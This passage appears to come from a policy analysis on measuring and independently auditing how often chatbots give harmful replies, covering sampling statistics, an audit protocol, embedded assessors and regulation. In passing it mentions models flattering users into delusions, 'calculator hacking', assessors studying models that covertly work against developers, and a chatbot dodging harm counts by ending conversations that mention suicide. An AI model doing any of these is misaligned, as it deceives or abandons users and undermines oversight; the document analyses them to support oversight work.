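OpenAI's simulation replaces only one reply, so it can miss harm that a new model would build up over a conversation. Suppose a new model flatters users slightly more than the old one, and after 40 replies some of them believe they have made a great scientific discovery. The old model's conversations would seldom reach that point, so the simulation would have few such conversations to test the new model on. The simulation can also overestimate harm. If the old model had already endorsed a user's delusion, the new one might play along even if it would never have endorsed the delusion first.

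In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. But the graders judged only the last reply, so they were poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up over a conversation. Simulating several turns also requires a model to play the user, and the model's messages may be unlike those of a real person in distress. Replaying a single reply gives only a rate per reply, not per conversation or per user.

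Very rare harms are hard to measure with any random sample. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The example service's rate of one in 100,000 replies is only twice that limit, and forecasting it to within 20% would require about 9.6 million replayed replies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

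The automated audit has a similar limit. It found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations, so Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least 10 times. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

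Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and weighting the results, as in the earlier section on sampling. At the example service, conversations with distressed users contain about 70,000 replies a week, and the old model gave 350 harmful ones. Replaying all 70,000 would give a fairly precise estimate of how often the new model gives these users harmful replies. The developer could even replay each message many times, which live traffic doesn't allow. The developer would still need a large random sample of all other conversations, because the new model might fail in situations that the old one handled well. Red-teaming can look for such failures, but it can't measure how often they would occur.

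## Let an outsider check the rate

The most precise rates come from logs that only the company can read, and the company benefits from a low figure. Outsiders who replay public conversations can estimate some live rates, but typically only to within a factor of three. To check a published figure properly, a regulator or independent assessor has to repeat part of the measurement inside the company.

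### How drug regulators check manufacturers

In a *pharmacovigilance inspection*, officials visit a drug manufacturer and examine how it handles reports of side effects. They might trace a batch of calls from patients to see whether staff recorded each one correctly and told the regulator on time. Regulators can also demand new research. In 2007, the US Congress gave the FDA the power to order a manufacturer to study a suspected serious risk of an approved drug.

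The inspection tests whether the company's records are complete, and the study can provide a rate. For a chatbot, a *sampled audit* can do both, because the conversations are already on the company's servers. The auditor draws a random sample of them and grades it by a fixed procedure.

### A protocol for the audit

Suppose the example service claims that 0.01% of its conversations contain a reply encouraging self-harm. An auditor could check the claim in seven steps:

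1. Fix the definition, the grading instructions and the pass mark before anyone draws a sample. Otherwise the company could respond to a bad result by counting only severe replies, which would cut the example service's rate tenfold.
2. Let the auditor pick a past week at random. A company that knew the dates in advance could run its chatbot more cautiously during the audit. The auditor can go back only as far as the company keeps conversations.
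3. Have the company lock its list of conversations, then let the auditor choose the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. To lock the list, the company gives the auditor a *hash*, a short code calculated from the list that changes if anybody alters an entry. Without the lock, the company could remove bad conversations after learning which ones the seed selects. If the company chose the seed, it could try many and keep the luckiest. Say the true rate is five times the claim. One sample of 10,000 then has a 4% chance of containing no more than one harmful conversation, but a company that tried 50 seeds would have an 87% chance of finding such a sample.
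4. Compare the list with total traffic, in case the company has left out temporary chats or a whole app. The auditor can check the list's length against a separate count, such as the number of replies the servers generated. They can also hold 30 conversations of their own through ordinary accounts and look for them in the list. If a random tenth of conversations were missing from the list, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 was missing too. Real omissions are seldom random, so the auditor should try every app and privacy setting.
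5. Mix known harmful conversations into the sample, to catch graders who are careless or lenient. If the graders flag 90 of 100 planted cases, their sensitivity for cases like these is probably between 83% and 94%. Harmful replies found in earlier audits make better plants than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The auditor removes the plants before calculating the rate.
6. Grade independently, on the company's own systems. The auditor's staff shouldn't see the company's verdicts, because they might copy its mistakes. Keeping the text on the company's computers protects users from leaks.
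7. Publish the counts, the confidence interval and every exclusion, whatever the result. This stops a company from releasing only the audits it passes, or from presenting a rate for part of its traffic as a rate for all of it.

The company needs to know the definition, but it doesn't need to see the auditor's worked examples or planted cases. If it saw them, it could train its own grader to do well on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an evaluator tested a model with prompts that Google couldn't see. A similar arrangement might let an auditor run a private grader over a company's logs.

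An audit also needs a definite claim to test. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She is writing about the risk of losing human control over AI, which nobody has settled how to measure. A harm rate is easier to standardise because it is a share of existing records, but companies don't always publish one. When OpenAI announced that unsatisfactory replies had fallen by 65% to 80%, it gave no rate for an auditor to test.

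### How large an error the audit can detect

If the example service's claim is true, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain one harmful conversation on average. It will contain three or more about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time. An auditor who accepts at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim therefore needs to find at least four harmful conversations before rejecting the claim.

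That makes the audit weak. If the true rate were twice the claim, the auditor would have only a 14% chance of finding four, so a company that reported half its true rate would pass six times out of seven. For an 80% chance of finding four, the true rate would have to be about 5.5 times the claim, or roughly 3,900 harmful conversations a week instead of 700. A larger sample can detect smaller errors:

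| Conversations graded | Harmful ones expected if the claim is true | Harmful ones needed to reject it | True rate that the audit would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 times the claim |
| 30,000 | 3 | 7 | 3.0 times |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 1.9 times |
| 1 million | 100 | 118 | 1.3 times |

Grading 100,000 conversations at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

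A second person should check every conversation that the auditor's staff mark as harmful, as in the company's own grading. If the staff wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 10,000 as harmful, the risk of rejecting a true claim would rise from 2% to 14%.

Passing this test does not prove the claim. An auditor who finds no harmful conversations in 10,000 can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.03%, three times the claim. A regulator could instead put the burden of proof on the company, for example by requiring 95% confidence that the rate is less than twice the claim. The company would then pass only if the auditor found no more than 12 harmful conversations in a sample of 100,000. A company whose claim was exactly right would pass about 79% of the time and could improve its chances by paying for a larger sample.

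The auditor can also concentrate on risky conversations. The example service's model grader flags 7,629 conversations a week. Suppose the company says that these include 630 of the 700 harmful ones. The auditor could run the grader and read every flagged conversation. If more than 700 were harmful, the company's claim would be false for that week, and the auditor wouldn't need a significance test.

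An auditor with time for 10,000 conversations could use the remaining 2,371 to check unflagged ones for harm that the grader missed. If only 70 harmful replies went unflagged, as the company claims, the sample has about a 2% chance of including any of them, so finding one would be enough to reject the claim. But about 4,700 harmful replies would have to be unflagged for the sample to have an 80% chance of including one, and the total would then be 7.7 times the company's claim. This design is worse than the simple random sample at detecting missed harm.

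The design works much better with 100,000 unflagged conversations. If there were about 390 missed replies instead of 70, the total would be about 1.5 times the claim, and the auditor would have an 80% chance of rejecting the claim. A simple random sample of similar size can reliably detect only a rate of 1.9 times the claim.

### What embedded assessors can examine

Until recently, outside assessors often needed the company's approval for what they published. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve METR's report.

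In October, Anthropic began giving METR what it calls employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions.

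METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could share its main conclusions about risk. METR partly disagreed with the company in a second document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

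An embedded assessor can therefore contradict a company in public, even if readers can't see all the evidence. Redaction should be less of a problem for a harm rate, because the main evidence is a handful of counts, which wouldn't help a competitor build a model.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the assessors and from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who quotes much of the announcement:

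| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably its monitoring systems later | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
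| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; no publication of results about internal-only models |

None of these projects measures how often ChatGPT gives users harmful replies. OpenAI says the first assessments cover models "during training and internal use". METR's two November reports on Anthropic don't cover rates of harm in live use either.

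Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short, even for its chosen subjects, of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

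For a harm-rate audit, access to the logs matters more than access to Slack. Talking to staff could still help, because an employee may know that one app stores its traffic somewhere else. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An auditor working under the same rule could check such a tip by holding a few test conversations in that app and seeing whether they appeared in the company's list.

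Some of the new terms would suit a harm-rate audit. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Other terms need more care. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a report on a harm rate should still give the rate for the week the auditor sampled, even if the company has since changed the model.

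### What regulators can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

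The AI Office could presumably ask a company for a harm rate it had already calculated, if the rate was relevant to one of its legal duties. For example, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of harmful manipulation. But the Act doesn't explicitly require companies to calculate such a rate. The power to evaluate models may not help much either, because testing a model doesn't show what real users ask it. It is unclear whether the Commission could use that power to sample chat logs.

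Staffing is another limit. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Grading 100,000 conversations for one harm at one company would occupy all of them for more than a week. The Act does let the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This channel might bring in tips about traffic that a company had left out.

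The EU's rules for online platforms are a better model for a harm-rate audit. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can also apply for the platforms' unpublished data to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request to protect trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide the data. A similar law for chatbots could let approved researchers grade a random sample on the company's systems. The existing law would apply to a chatbot only if the chatbot counted as a platform or search engine.

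US states have started to require checks and reports, but not of harm rates. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires the largest AI developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Research. These audits check whether a company follows the rules, so they would presumably test a harm rate only if the rules required one.

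California's annual reports on companion chatbots won't supply a rate either. As passed in 2025, the law requires operators to count their crisis-service referrals and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. It doesn't require them to report the number of users, conversations or harmful replies, so nobody could use the reports to compare operators of different sizes.

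### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It will describe how OpenAI detects and responds to violence and other safety problems, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't listed the statistics it will include, so it's unclear whether the report will give a rate of harmful replies.

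In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure alongside new limits on what ChatGPT tells people about weapons and past attacks.

The number of referrals doesn't show how many users threatened violence. Dividing 200 by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier gives about one referral per 4 million users, but OpenAI refers a case only if its systems flag the conversation and trained staff judge that someone is in imminent and credible danger. If the systems became twice as good at finding such conversations, referrals could double without any change in users' behaviour. Referrals could also fall because OpenAI had raised its threshold or had too few reviewers.

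Referrals also concern what users wrote, not what the chatbot wrote. A user could plan an attack while ChatGPT refused every request for help, or ChatGPT could help someone whose plans nobody noticed. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer's lawyer, who denies the accusation, argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the files wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had encouraged him.

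OpenAI could make the new report much more useful by including the rate of harmful replies in a random sample of conversations and the number of conversations graded. The referral count would then be a separate measure of how often OpenAI contacts the police.

### Whether the law should require such reports

Social media companies already publish reports on how much harmful content people see. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI companies should have to publish such reports too. In them, companies would define each kind of harmful output, explain how they detect it, state how often it occurs, and assess how well their safeguards work.

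They argue that chatbots need this even more than social media does. Outsiders can see many harmful posts for themselves, but chatbot conversations are private. Without real rates, researchers don't know which harms to work on first, and regulators can't tell whether companies enforce their own rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection about cost by pointing out that a company only has to analyse a small sample. That is true for common problems such as flattery, but for a harm as rare as the example service's, the efficient design described earlier requires people to read about 142,000 conversations. If graders cost $50 an hour, each estimate would cost about $118,000. The number of conversations depends on how rare the harm is and how good the screen is, and hardly at all on the size of the service, so the cost would be trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious burden for a small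 company. A regulator could require frequent estimates only from the largest services and accept a wider margin of error from the others.

Privacy is a stronger objection to having outside auditors grade conversations than to publishing the total, because grading requires another group of people to read private conversations. The law could require the safeguards described earlier, such as limiting access to a few trained readers on a secure system, though some users would still object.

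Companies may also not want competitors to see their traffic figures or the topics that people discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the market is already too concentrated, so consumers would benefit if disclosure helped rivals. Lawmakers could require reports without accepting that argument, because a company could publish its harm rate and sample size and give the exact traffic totals to the regulator in confidence.

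The hardest problem is that a company could lower its published rate by looking less carefully. If the example service counted only the harmful replies that its grader flags and staff confirm, it would report 630 a week. A worse grader that caught half as many would cut the figure to 315 without making users any safer, and a company that had invested in the better grader would look twice as dangerous.

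Regulators can remove much of this incentive by requiring companies to grade a random sample of unflagged conversations and publish the upper limit of the confidence interval beside the estimate. A company that grades 1,000 conversations and finds no harm would then have to report that the rate could be as high as 0.3%. A company that grades 100,000 and finds 10 harmful ones could report an upper limit of 0.017%, so it would look better for having checked more.

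That rule wouldn't stop companies from lowering the rate in ways that hurt users. A chatbot could avoid almost every harmful reply about suicide by ending the conversation whenever somebody mentioned it. On the severity scale used earlier, ignoring a sign of risk is only a mild failure and doesn't count as harmful. The report should also include the rate of mild failures and the share of distressed users whom the chatbot refuses to answer.
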